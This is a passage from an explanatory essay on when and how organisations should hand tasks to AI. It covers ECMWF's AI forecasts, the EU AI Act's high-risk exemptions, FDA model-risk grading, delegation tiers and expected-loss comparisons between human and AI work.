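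Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

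However, most weather services statistically correct the output of a physics-based model before using it. After a standard correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, about the same as the AI. The AI systems still scored better on predicting the probability of a record. On that score, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics-based ensemble by 24% and GenCast by 21%, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble. A service that compared the AI with the raw model would rightly conclude that the AI was better, but would overestimate how much it would gain from using it.

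This study covers one year and one kind of extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) covers pressure, wind and rain as well as temperature, and uses a statistical adjustment to compare single forecasts fairly. In most settings, AI models again gave the most informative forecasts of extremes. Without that adjustment, a single AI forecast still tends to underestimate extremes.

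### What the older model still supplies

AIFS has not made the physics-based model redundant, because every AIFS forecast starts from that model's analysis. Most AI weather models were also trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with an earlier version of the physics-based model. In a presentation to users, ECMWF (2026) called the need for the analysis a "hard dependency" and said that standalone AI systems were not yet operationally proven. The physics-based system was also the only one that could supply the full range of forecasts at the resolution users need.

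The dependency caused trouble in 2026, when ECMWF was preparing an IFS upgrade. The upgrade made the analysis more accurate and improved the physics-based forecasts. But *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF started the existing AIFS from the better analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. AIFS had learned to work with the old analysis, including its peculiarities.

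ECMWF retrained AIFS with five months of trial data from the new system and switched both over on 12 May 2026. The new AIFS was better in several respects. For example, it forecast waves for the first time, with wave-height errors about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's. But it had not fully adapted to the new analysis in the Arctic. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found temperature errors there up to 30% larger than before when they compared the forecasts with the analysis. When compared with actual measurements, the AI ensemble was still generally more accurate there than the physics-based one.

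ECMWF is working on an AI that forecasts directly from observations. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, describes a prototype that runs daily in real time without the physics-based analysis, using only some of the available observations. On 4 December, ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. According to Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, these match the skill of the physics-based ensemble in weeks two to six, but the model behind them, a relative of AIFS, was still trained on ECMWF's reconstructions and analyses.

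### Is substitution a myth?

Even when one computer program took over from another, the people around it had new work to do. ECMWF's staff now have to retrain the AI when the physics-based model changes, coordinate the two releases and keep a list of the AI's peculiar faults. Dekker and Woods had this kind of effect in mind when they called substitution a myth in 2002.

Dekker and Woods object to the idea that an organisation can swap a machine in for a person and leave everything else as it was. Someone has to set the machine up, watch it, interpret its output and take over when it fails. They concluded that designers should spend less time dividing tasks between people and machines and more time on how the two will work together.

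In the dictation example, the doctor now has to read each letter closely, because a speech model can turn "no evidence of cancer" into "evidence of cancer" without marking the phrase as uncertain. Somebody also has to teach the model the names of new drugs. If the hospital compares only the model's typing with the secretary's, it will miss this extra work.

But it can still compare the whole old workflow with the whole new one. It could take a month of letters done each way and count the hours that secretaries and doctors spent on them, the mistakes that reached patients, and the delays when someone was ill or the system was down. The objection doesn't apply to this comparison, which does not assume that the rest of the work stays the same. The comparison also shows whether patients get accurate letters on time at a reasonable cost, which is what the hospital cares about.

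Experiments support testing the person and the AI together. Afroogh and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two combined. Combinations usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the AI improved results by about half a standard deviation when people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened results by about the same amount when the AI was better. A manager who knows how well each performs alone therefore cannot assume that the pair will do at least as well as the better one.

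A month-long trial of two workflows is too short to show whether doctors will stop reading the letters closely, or whether people will lose the skill to do the task themselves. The hospital also needs to run the trial while it still has a secretary, because afterwards it will have nothing to compare the AI with. The trial can also show which workflow is better without showing how to improve either, the question that most interested Dekker and Woods.

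### When a decision aid does the analysis

Organisations can also be wrong about which workflow they have. Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers a tool that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it, with reasons. The insurer regards this as support, because the handler makes the decision. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that tools like this often automate the analysis they were meant to support. The handler used to read the claim, work out what mattered and form a view. Now she starts with the tool's recommendation and checks whether it makes sense. She still signs the decision, but the AI has replaced her in much of the thinking behind it.

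Other designs leave more of the analysis to the person. A tool could prompt the handler with questions about her reasoning without offering an answer. It could also set out evidence for and against several explanations without recommending one, although the AI would then have done part of the analysis. Some designers make people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Holmberg and colleagues accept that this gets people thinking again, but point out that the handler then has to make sense of an analysis she took no part in.

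Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment of their own. They do not want every tool to work this way, and they think a high degree of automation may be fine when little is at stake or time is short. Still, the argument gives organisations a good reason to check whether anyone works out an answer before seeing the AI's.

People who build these systems tend to look at who makes the decision. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. They were generally comfortable with a language model as a tool under clear human control, and more hesitant when it acted like a teammate and it was unclear who was responsible for the result. One engineer said, "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine." Looking at who decides is a reasonable way to settle who is accountable,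 but it doesn't settle whether the AI has taken over the analysis, since the insurer's claims handler could also say "I'm still deciding."

### The legal test in the EU AI Act

European law also looks beyond who makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those for certain uses in eight fields listed in an annex, such as recruitment and education. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

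- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among job applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school could use such a system to flag essays that a teacher seems to have marked unusually harshly.
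- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating the documents in a file.

Under the Act, none of the four applies to a system that profiles people, so any such system on the list is high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, behaviour or performance at work. A tool that predicts how well each job applicant would perform is therefore high-risk, even if the recruiter uses its predictions only to prepare and reads every application herself.

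The test only partly matches the four cases above. An AI that checks finished work is a good candidate for the exemption, but so is one that replaces a clerk in a narrow procedural task. The test depends mostly on how much the AI influences the decision about a person. It does not cover whether the AI does the work better than whoever did it before, or whether anyone could go back to doing it.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a human in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk class because, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains, adding a person does not change what the system is for. That person's role may still help a provider, the company that develops or markets the system, to show that the system meets one of the four conditions for exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas,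 the Commission wants those conditions read narrowly. The exemption does not cover a component of a larger system, such as an AI agent, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone.

Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a change of use can change the classification. If the school began using the essay checker to set marks, the exempt system could become high-risk, and the school could then take on the legal duties of a provider.

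The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) notes that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI was not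 delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

### How long the old way remains a fallback

An organisation can fall back on the person or tool that an AI replaced only until it dismantles the old way of working, which can happen gradually. A hospital might leave a secretary's post empty after she retires, let the licence for its old dictation software lapse and give her desk to someone else, without any of these steps looking like a decision to depend on the AI.

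Keeping the old tool is not always enough, because it can get worse even if nobody changes it. ECMWF used to run four AI models from outside developers alongside its own systems. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes tests of these models with the new analysis, carried out before the May 2026 upgrade. Two were largely unaffected, but GraphCast and Aurora became less accurate even though their developers had changed nothing. Both had been trained further on ECMWF's more recent analyses, which improved their forecasts but made them more sensitive to changes in the analysis. An old model that a bank keeps in reserve could deteriorate in the same way if the bank changes how it records customers' transactions.

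ECMWF stopped running all four. This carried little risk because they were experimental, newer AI forecasts were available from the German, Canadian and American weather services, and anyone who wanted the old ones could still run them with ECMWF's open data. Switching off the physics-based model would be much riskier, because AIFS would lose both its starting point and its fallback.

That protection may not last. If ECMWF succeeds in forecasting straight from observations, the AI and the physics-based model will be better fallbacks for each other, because a fault in the analysis will no longer affect both. ECMWF gives resilience as one reason for the work. But the AI would no longer depend on the physics-based model, and someone looking for savings might ask why ECMWF still pays for that model, which is the more expensive of the two.

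An organisation can lose its fallback even when the AI replaced nobody. The housing office's chatbot began as a night service, and at first the office could have switched it off and gone back to answering questions in the morning. If the office later closes its daytime phone line because so many tenants use the chatbot, switching off the chatbot would leave tenants with no answer in the morning either.

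## How much weight may an AI's output carry in a decision?

An AI's output can be the only evidence for a decision or one piece of evidence among several. Suppose a water company must decide whether to tell a town to boil its tap water. If it relies only on an AI's analysis of sensor readings, it will be wrong whenever the AI is. If it also tests a water sample in a lab, the test may reveal the AI's mistake. But if the company wrongly declares the water safe, people will drink the same contaminated water whichever evidence it used.

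Medicines regulators grade model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is the weight of the AI's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong decision would cause, whatever led to it. The higher the two grades, the more proof a company needs that its model is good enough for the job.

### From simulations to AI

The scheme comes from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for judging whether a computer simulation of a medical device is credible enough for its purpose. "V&V" stands for verification (checking that the software calculates correctly) and validation (checking that its results match reality). A manufacturer might simulate how many times an artificial heart valve can open and close before it cracks. If the manufacturer also tests real valves until they break, less depends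 on the simulation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used these ideas in its guidance on simulations of medical devices. In January 2025 it applied them to AI in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office work, such as drafting a submission, that does not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study. The FDA had already encountered AI in submissions before this draft, and its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

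The guidance was still a draft in November 2026, according to *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026). The FDA's drug centre has added guidance on AI to its publication plans, according to the professional society RAPS (*CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). But the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer left in 2026, and Bilodeau (2026) reported uncertainty about how quickly the agency's AI plans would move forward (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Under an executive order, the FDA now calls AI "super intelligence", and its web page on the subject (2026) describes a regulatory framework for it as a priority. Even if finalised, the guidance would not bind companies, which could use another approach that met the law.

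### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction.

1. The company states the question it wants to answer. In earlier trials of the drug, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing, but the results showed that some were at low risk. The question is which participants can safely go home.
2. The company describes what the AI will do and what other evidence it will use, which the FDA calls the "context of use". Here, the AI predicts each participant's risk from laboratory results and other information collected at the start of the trial. Nothing else determines who goes home.
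3. The company grades the risk. Model influence is high because the AI alone determines who goes home. Decision consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The overall grade, which the FDA calls "model risk", is therefore high.
4. The company plans how to show that the model is credible for this use. The plan describes the model, the data, the training and the tests. The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for example by coming from a different clinical trial.
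5. The company carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. The company reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The company and the FDA consider whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the company can bring in other evidence, test the model more rigorously, develop it with more data, add safeguards or change the type of model. It can also revise the proposed use or abandon it.

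For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little of the information in step 4. For a high-risk model, it may ask for all of that information and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria, though it sets no numerical pass mark. If a person will work with the AI, the FDA wants the company to test the two together. The example stops at step 3, so a company can see how the FDA would rate a model's risk but not how much evidence would satisfy the agency.

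### What a second source of evidence changes

In the FDA's other example, a manufacturer uses an AI to check from images whether each vial of an injectable drug contains the right amount. Staff also measure a sample from each batch before releasing it. Decision consequence is high because a vial with too little in it could lead to a medication error. But the FDA grades model influence as low because of the staff's measurements, so the overall risk is medium.

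The company in the first example could likewise add a separate blood test and send a participant home only if the AI and the test both indicate low risk. Model influence would fall because the AI's output would no longer be the only basis for the decision. If model influence fell to low, the overall risk would become medium, as with the vials. Decision consequence would stay high, because a participant wrongly sent home would be in as much danger as before.

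The more often the test makes the same mistakes as the AI, the less it protects participants. Suppose that, of the participants who need to stay in hospital, the AI wrongly clears 4% and the test 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will clear only 0.4%. But if the test clears everyone the AI wrongly clears, both will clear 4%, and the test adds no protection.

The rule for combining the results also matters. If the company sent people home when *either* the AI or the test indicated low risk, and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the test's, it would wrongly send home 13.6% of those who needed to stay. This is more than three times as many as with the AI alone, even though the AI would have less influence than before. A company should write down how it will combine its evidence, as well as how much weight each piece carries.

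The FDA's low grade for the vials also seems too low for one kind of fault. Measuring a sample will probably reveal a machine that underfills a whole batch, but not one that occasionally underfills a single vial. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 will contain no underfilled vials 98% of the time, so the AI is close to being the only check for faults like that.

Decision consequence differs slightly from criticality, which is only about the amount of harm. For decision consequence, the FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The FDA also says that companies should grade the consequence without regard to how they use the model. So in the drug trial, the company can consider how often people who need monitoring have the reaction, but not how often the AI identifies them correctly. Otherwise, an accurate model would make the decision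 look less serious.

### The international guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and the drug industry, uses the same two grades in M15, its January 2026 guideline on models in drug development. M15 is mainly about mechanistic models, which represent how a disease or drug works in the body. *Assumptions, Modeling and Risks* (Mielke, Akacha and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to the consultation asked for more explicit guidance on AI, but the ICH did not add it to the final text.

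M15 has a separate grade for "model impact", meaning how far an approach departs from normal regulatory practice. This is useful because a method's familiarity is not a reliable guide to its safety.

Mielke and colleagues, who work for drug companies, tried out M15's assessment table on an illustrative trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial compares a new treatment with a standard one, but will take a long time to show which patients live longer. The company therefore wants to borrow survival data from patients receiving the same standard treatment in another trial. It would use a statistical model, rather than AI, that gives the borrowed data less weight if the two groups of patients differ.

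They graded influence as medium, because the trial's own patients remain the main evidence and the company would use the borrowed data only if the drug had already succeeded on the trial's main measure. They graded the consequence of a wrong conclusion about survival as high, and the overall risk as medium. The overall risk in the FDA's vial example was also medium, although the model's influence there was low. So the combined grade, like VITAL's single score, can hide a difference, in this case in how much a decision depends on a model.

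Mielke and colleagues also compare the risk of borrowing data with the risk of not borrowing it. The cautious choice of not borrowing can be more dangerous, because a company that relies only on its own early survival data might take longer to notice that a drug is harming people.

### Digital twins: from a small adjustment to a missing control group

Clinical trials usually compare people who receive a new treatment with a control group who do not. In these trials, a digital twin is a model that predicts how a patient's illness will develop. Yang, a statistician at the drug company AbbVie, divides the uses of digital twins into five levels by how much of a trial's data the model generates.

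| Level | What the model generates | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prognostic score | One predicted outcome for each participant | Making the comparison between the groups more precise |
| 2. Response trajectory | The results that participants have not had yet | Deciding early whether to carry on developing a drug |
| 3. Virtual control | The results that treated participants would have had in the control group | Adding to a control group or replacing it |
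| 4. Synthetic population | Profiles of patients like those in another trial | Comparing a drug indirectly with a competitor's |
| 5. Fully synthetic trial | Both the patients and their results | Rehearsing a trial before anyone enrols |

Each level uses more generated data than the last, but the model's influence on the decision does not necessarily increase. At level 5 the model generates all the data, but a company that uses it to choose between two trial designs will still run the real trial. At level 3 the treated patients are real, yet the model could have far more influence on whether a regulator approves the drug.

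At level 1, the model predicts how each participant would do without the new treatment, using only information collected before treatment starts. Statisticians then adjust for this prediction when they compare the groups. This reduces the variance of the estimated treatment effect by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results within each group. With a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by 16%, so a trial that needed 1,000 participants could achieve the same precision with about 840. Yang cites an analysis of an Alzheimer's trial in which the reduction was about 9–15%, depending on the outcome.

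Influence is low here because the trial still compares real people whom the researchers assigned to groups at random. Poor predictions reduce the trial's precision but do not create a false treatment effect. Level 1 also has the strongest regulatory support. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a favourable opinion on one such method, PROCOVA, for mid- and late-stage trials with continuous outcomes, such as scores on a memory test.

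In *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026) apply the FDA's seven steps to a company's use of the model to recruit fewer people. They argue that the model's influence ranges from low to high, increasing with the number of participants the company cuts. They work for Unlearn.AI, which develops digital twins, and Parexel, which runs clinical trials. Fakhouri was previously a contact at the FDA for the draft guidance.

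Suppose the company plans a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and cuts it from 1,000 participants to 840 because it expects a correlation of 0.4. If the correlation turns out to be 0.2, the company would have needed 960 participants to keep that 80% chance, and with 840 its chance falls to about 75%. Smith and colleagues suggest checking the model's performance partway through the trial, without revealing which treatment anyone received, so that the company can recruit more people if necessary.

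Smith and colleagues grade the decision consequence as low, because a trial that is too small is still valid and the company bears the risk of missing a real effect. This is debatable, because patients also lose if a company abandons a drug that works, and a smaller trial is less likely to reveal rare side effects. If half the participants receive the drug, and a side effect affects one person in 500 who takes it, the chance of seeing at least one case falls from 63% with 1,000 participants to 57% with 840. Smith and colleagues ask only whether the trial is large enough to show that the drug works. A company that also asked whether it was large enough to show that the drug was safe might give a higher grade.

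The model has the most influence when its predictions replace the control group. Suppose treated patients improve by 5 points on a symptom scale, and a model trained on past patients predicts that they would have improved by 2 points on standard care. The drug appears to add 3 points. But if standard care has got better and patients now improve by 4 points on it, the drug adds only 1. Without a control group, the trial's own data would not reveal the mistake, even if the model had predicted earlier patients' results well. Yang therefore rates this use high on both influence and consequence when a company relies on it for a regulatory conclusion. Adding modelled patients to a smaller control group is less risky, because researchers can still compare the predictions with some real results.

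### Grading everyday work

The FDA's grades determine how much evidence a model needs but don't cover who should supervise it afterwards. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose linking the grades to supervision, with a human in the loop when the risk is medium or high and a human on the loop when it is low. One of their low-risk examples is an AI that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the difficult ones to a person. This is low-risk only if something other than the AI establishes which reports are non-serious. If the AI also does this, it has a lot of influence over whether anyone looks at a serious report.

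*HAIF* goes further and gives teams a table for deciding how much of a task to delegate. A team looks up its grades for the task and for the AI's record, and the table gives one of four tiers:

- In tier 1, a person does the work with help from the AI.
- In tier 2, the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it.
- In tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if they have no earlier data.
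- In tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out occasional audits.

| Task and the AI's record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined, easy to check, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Clearly defined, easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Clearly defined, moderately easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
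| Moderately well defined, moderately easy to check, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderately well defined, moderately easy to check, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record yet | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

Suppose a law firm wants to use an AI to format the references in its internal research notes. The task is clearly defined and easy to check, and an error would do little harm. The AI has no record at the firm, so it starts in tier 1 as a pilot, however good it is at other things. It can move to tier 3 once its record is established and to tier 4 once that record is mature.

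The firm also wants the AI to summarise leases for clients. This task is only moderately well defined and moderately easy to check, and a client could lose a lot of money if the summary leaves out a deadline for ending the lease. Under the table, the firm may not use the AI for this task if the AI has no record or an emerging one. If the AI has an established record, the firm may use it at tier 1.

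This is a problem because under *HAIF* an AI can improve its record only through work at lower tiers, and a new high-consequence task has no lower tier. The firm could get round this by having the AI summarise leases from closed cases and comparing its summaries with what the firm's solicitors wrote at the time. Mistakes in those summaries would harm nobody, so the table would allow a pilot.

Moving up a tier is deliberately slow. *HAIF* recommends at least three work cycles before moving from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and another eight before tier 4. For a team that works in two-week cycles, that is at least 32 weeks. If the firm treats each new version of a model as a new system, the supplier may replace the model before it reaches tier 4. Moving down is immediate after a critical error, and anyone on the team can trigger it without approval. This difference makes sense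 because a team under pressure to save time will always have reasons to move a task up.

The table also has no row for seven of the 36 possible combinations of definition, ease of checking and the AI's record. One of the seven is a clearly defined, easily checked task for which the AI has an emerging record, a stage the law firm's references would have to pass through.

*HAIF* includes an invented example of a software team, whose tiers do not always match the paper's table. The table's only row for an emerging record gives tier 1 at medium consequence and no AI at high consequence. But the team puts its user documentation, which has medium consequence, in tier 2, and lets the AI help with a script that moves live customer data, which has high consequence. Since the paper's own example departs from the table, other teams probably will too, and they should at least write down their reasons.

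The table is also hard to apply when someone develops a strategy with a chatbot over 40 exchanges, because there is no single output to check and no clear line between the person's ideas and the AI's. *HAIF* treats this as tier 1 and suggests that people pause every 25 to 30 minutes to say in their own words what they have decided and why. If they cannot, the AI may have more influence than tier 1 implies.

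### A trial of 18 criteria

So far, these grading schemes have mostly been tried on imaginary cases. The FDA's examples are hypothetical, Mielke and colleagues used an invented cancer trial as their example, and *HAIF* was published without field testing. Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried their criteria on real work, but only on a small scale.

They wanted to help organisations choose between three ways of using AI. In automation, the AI does the whole task. In augmentation, it gives a person information or advice. In collaboration, the person and the AI go back and forth until they reach a decision. They used earlier research to draw up 18 criteria, including how complex and uncertain the task is, whether mistakes would be serious, whether workers need to keep their skills and whether they enjoy the work. Answers that favoured automation scored the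 fewest points, those that favoured augmentation scored more, and those that favoured collaboration scored the most. Some criteria counted more than others.

The researchers interviewed 24 experts about growing protein crystals, identifying genes and digitising collections of biological specimens. They divided each kind of work into three tasks. Three researchers scored one task as a trial run and adjusted the wording and weights. Two researchers then scored each of the nine tasks using the interviews.

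The two researchers agreed on roughly 65% of their scores. About 20% were direct opposites, such as yes and no, and another 15% differed by less, such as medium and high. The format explains some of the opposite scores, since 12 of the 18 criteria were yes-or-no questions, where any disagreement produces opposite answers. But the researchers were colleagues who had worked on the criteria and used the same interviews, so managers in different departments would probably agree less.

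The final scores fell into three groups. Photographing specimens scored 16, which the researchers took to favour automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30, favouring augmentation. Identifying gene structure, identifying gene function and choosing follow-up conditions for growing better crystals each scored 35, favouring collaboration. This broadly matched the researchers' expectation that routine tasks would score lowest and complex, uncertain ones highest.

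However, adding up the points made photographing specimens the best candidate for automation, even though the researchers had marked it as a high-stakes task, because its low scores on other criteria outweighed the stakes. In the FDA's scheme, a high consequence limits how low the risk grade can go, and in *HAIF* it limits how high the tier can go, whatever the other answers. The CSIRO weights also gave less importance to ethical reasons for keeping a decision with a person than to staff overwork. Irons and colleagues recognise that an ethical reason might need to rule out automation altogether, but none of the nine tasks raised one, so the trial could not show how the criteria would handle it.

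The trial also did not test whether the recommendations were good, which would have required building the tools and comparing how well people worked with them. The researchers did the scoring themselves, although they intend the criteria for people without their training. They suspect that choosing how to use AI by the total score may be too simplistic, and that the criteria may be more useful as a list of things to find out about a task first.

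## How well must an AI perform before it takes over a task?

Grading a task settles how much evidence an organisation should ask for, but not how good the AI's results have to be. They don't have to be perfect, since people make mistakes too. An AI that is wrong more often than a person can still be worth using if its errors do little harm, but disastrous errors can make an AI a bad choice even if it is wrong less often.

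### Comparing expected losses

The usual way to compare the options is by expected loss, which is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. Adding the cost of doing the work gives a total for each arrangement:

- Person alone: C + e × L
- AI alone: C′ + e′ × L
- AI with a human check: C′ + k + e′ × (1 − s) × L

C and C′ are the costs of using the person and the AI, e and e′ are their error rates, and L is the cost of an error. The check costs k and catches a share s of the AI's errors.

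Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freight company fills in customs declarations. A clerk's time costs £12 per declaration, and the clerk gets 3% of them wrong. An AI costs £1 per declaration and gets 5% wrong. A clerk can check the AI's work for another £4. The average cost of a declaration then depends on how much an error costs and how many errors the check catches.

| Arrangement | Error costs £100 | Error costs £500 | Error costs £5,000 |
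|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | £15.00 | £27.00 | £162.00 |
| AI alone | £6.00 | £26.00 | £251.00 |
| AI, check catches 70% | £6.50 | £12.50 | £80.00 |
| AI, check catches 30% | £8.50 | £22.50 | £180.00 |
| AI, check catches 10% | £9.50 | £27.50 | £230.00 |

When an error costs £100, the company should use the AI without a check. At £500, a check is worth having if it catches at least 30% of errors, but one that catches only 10% costs more than it saves. At £5,000, using the AI with a good check is much cheaper than using the clerk, but if the check catches only 30% of errors, the clerk should do the work from scratch.

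The check saves more than it costs when s × e′ × L is greater than k. A check that catches 70% of errors is worthwhile once an error costs more than about £114, and one that catches 30% is worthwhile above about £267. The company has to measure what share of errors its own clerks catch, because a wrong guess could lead it to choose the wrong arrangement.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for single items, such as the total on an invoice. Review has the lower expected loss when q < 1 − r − k/L, where q is the probability that the AI is right, r is the error rate that remains after review, k is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. If r is 1.5%, a review costs £4 and an error costs £500, the company should review any item the AI is less than 97.7% likely to have right. If an error costs £100,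 the threshold is 94.5%. If the company used one threshold for every kind of document, it would therefore review some too much and others too little.

The time staff take to check AI output also matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In the simulation, if staff could check each AI flag in 2.5 minutes, ordinary reviews chosen by risk typically cost 8.0 times as much as a combination of AI flags and ordinary reviews. If each check took 10 minutes, the ratio fell to 4.2.

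An AI can also do the checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude models drafts to review and told them that a full check took 27 minutes and that a missed error wasted 10 hours. With those figures, checking saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In almost every review, the models checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two close to that error rate. The paper also compared reviewed drafts from a cheaper model with unreviewed drafts from a stronger one, on 20 sets of documents. No errors slipped through either way, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, so using a stronger model is sometimes better than adding a check.

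A check can also do harm, because people sometimes "correct" answers that were right. If the freight clerks wrongly change 1% of the AI's correct declarations, the check is still worthwhile when the AI gets 5% wrong, since it removes 3.5 errors per 100 declarations and adds about one. But if the AI improves to 0.5% wrong, the same check more than doubles the number of errors.

Emanuel and Khosla (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, make a similar argument about doctors. According to Medical Economics, they think that where AI is consistently better than people, it also does better alone than with a person. The freight example shows how this could happen, and that it depends on how often the checkers introduce errors into correct work, which varies by task.

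### A rule for handing over the task

Economists have turned this kind of comparison into a general rule. According to Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, moving a task from a person to an AI lowers an organisation's costs when:

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

R is the risk of using the person, R′ is the risk of using the AI, and λ converts risk into money according to how much the organisation minds it. R includes mistakes, absence and resignation. R′ is a weighted sum of unreliability, legal trouble and damage to the organisation's reputation. A hospital, for example, might give more weight to legal trouble, and a shop to reputation.

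If λR is the expected cost of errors, then under the rule the AI should handle the customs declarations when an error costs £500, because the AI's £26 is less than the clerk's £27. The AI's cost also includes a share of its development cost. If the company spent £20,000 setting it up and files only 2,000 declarations, that adds £10 to each one and the clerk is cheaper. Over 100,000 declarations it adds only 20p, and the AI is cheaper. A large firm and a small one could therefore make opposite choices about the same AI, even if its error rate is the same.

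Under this model, the whole task goes to the worker with the lowest cost, unless there is a tie or a rule that people must do some of it. Different tasks can still go to different workers. The model leaves out human checking, so the task would go to the AI alone at £26, even though the AI with human checking costs £12.50. Banerjee and colleagues offer their results as theory and have not tested them on real firms. The organisation must also supply the risk weights, which are the hardest part of the calculation.

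### Why average accuracy is not enough

The clerk and the AI may make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a newer AI gets 2% of declarations wrong, compared with the clerk's 3%. If the clerk mostly misspells addresses, her errors might cost £500 on average. If the AI sometimes lists lithium batteries as ordinary goods, its errors might cost £1,500. The expected loss is then £15 per declaration for the clerk and £30 for the AI, even though the AI is more accurate.

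Giving serious errors more weight in an overall score helps, but Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, one system can still score higher than another while doing worse on the part that matters most. For example, an AI can read thousands of words on bank statements correctly but drop the minus sign from a payment. Lonkar therefore sets a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts or account numbers, and the AI has to meet every limit whatever its average. The organisation must choose the limits before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to loosen them.

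Overall accuracy also gives no indication of whether the person and the AI go wrong on the same cases, which determines how much one can help the other. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both are wrong as:

e × e′ + ρ × √(e(1 − e) × e′(1 − e′))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If each is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5%, and nobody will find those errors by comparing their answers.

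*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people and an AI got the same questions wrong, using 3,957 questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people got 62.5% right, and the AI got 65.3% right. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of questions, and only the AI was right on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with an expected 13% if their errors had been unrelated.

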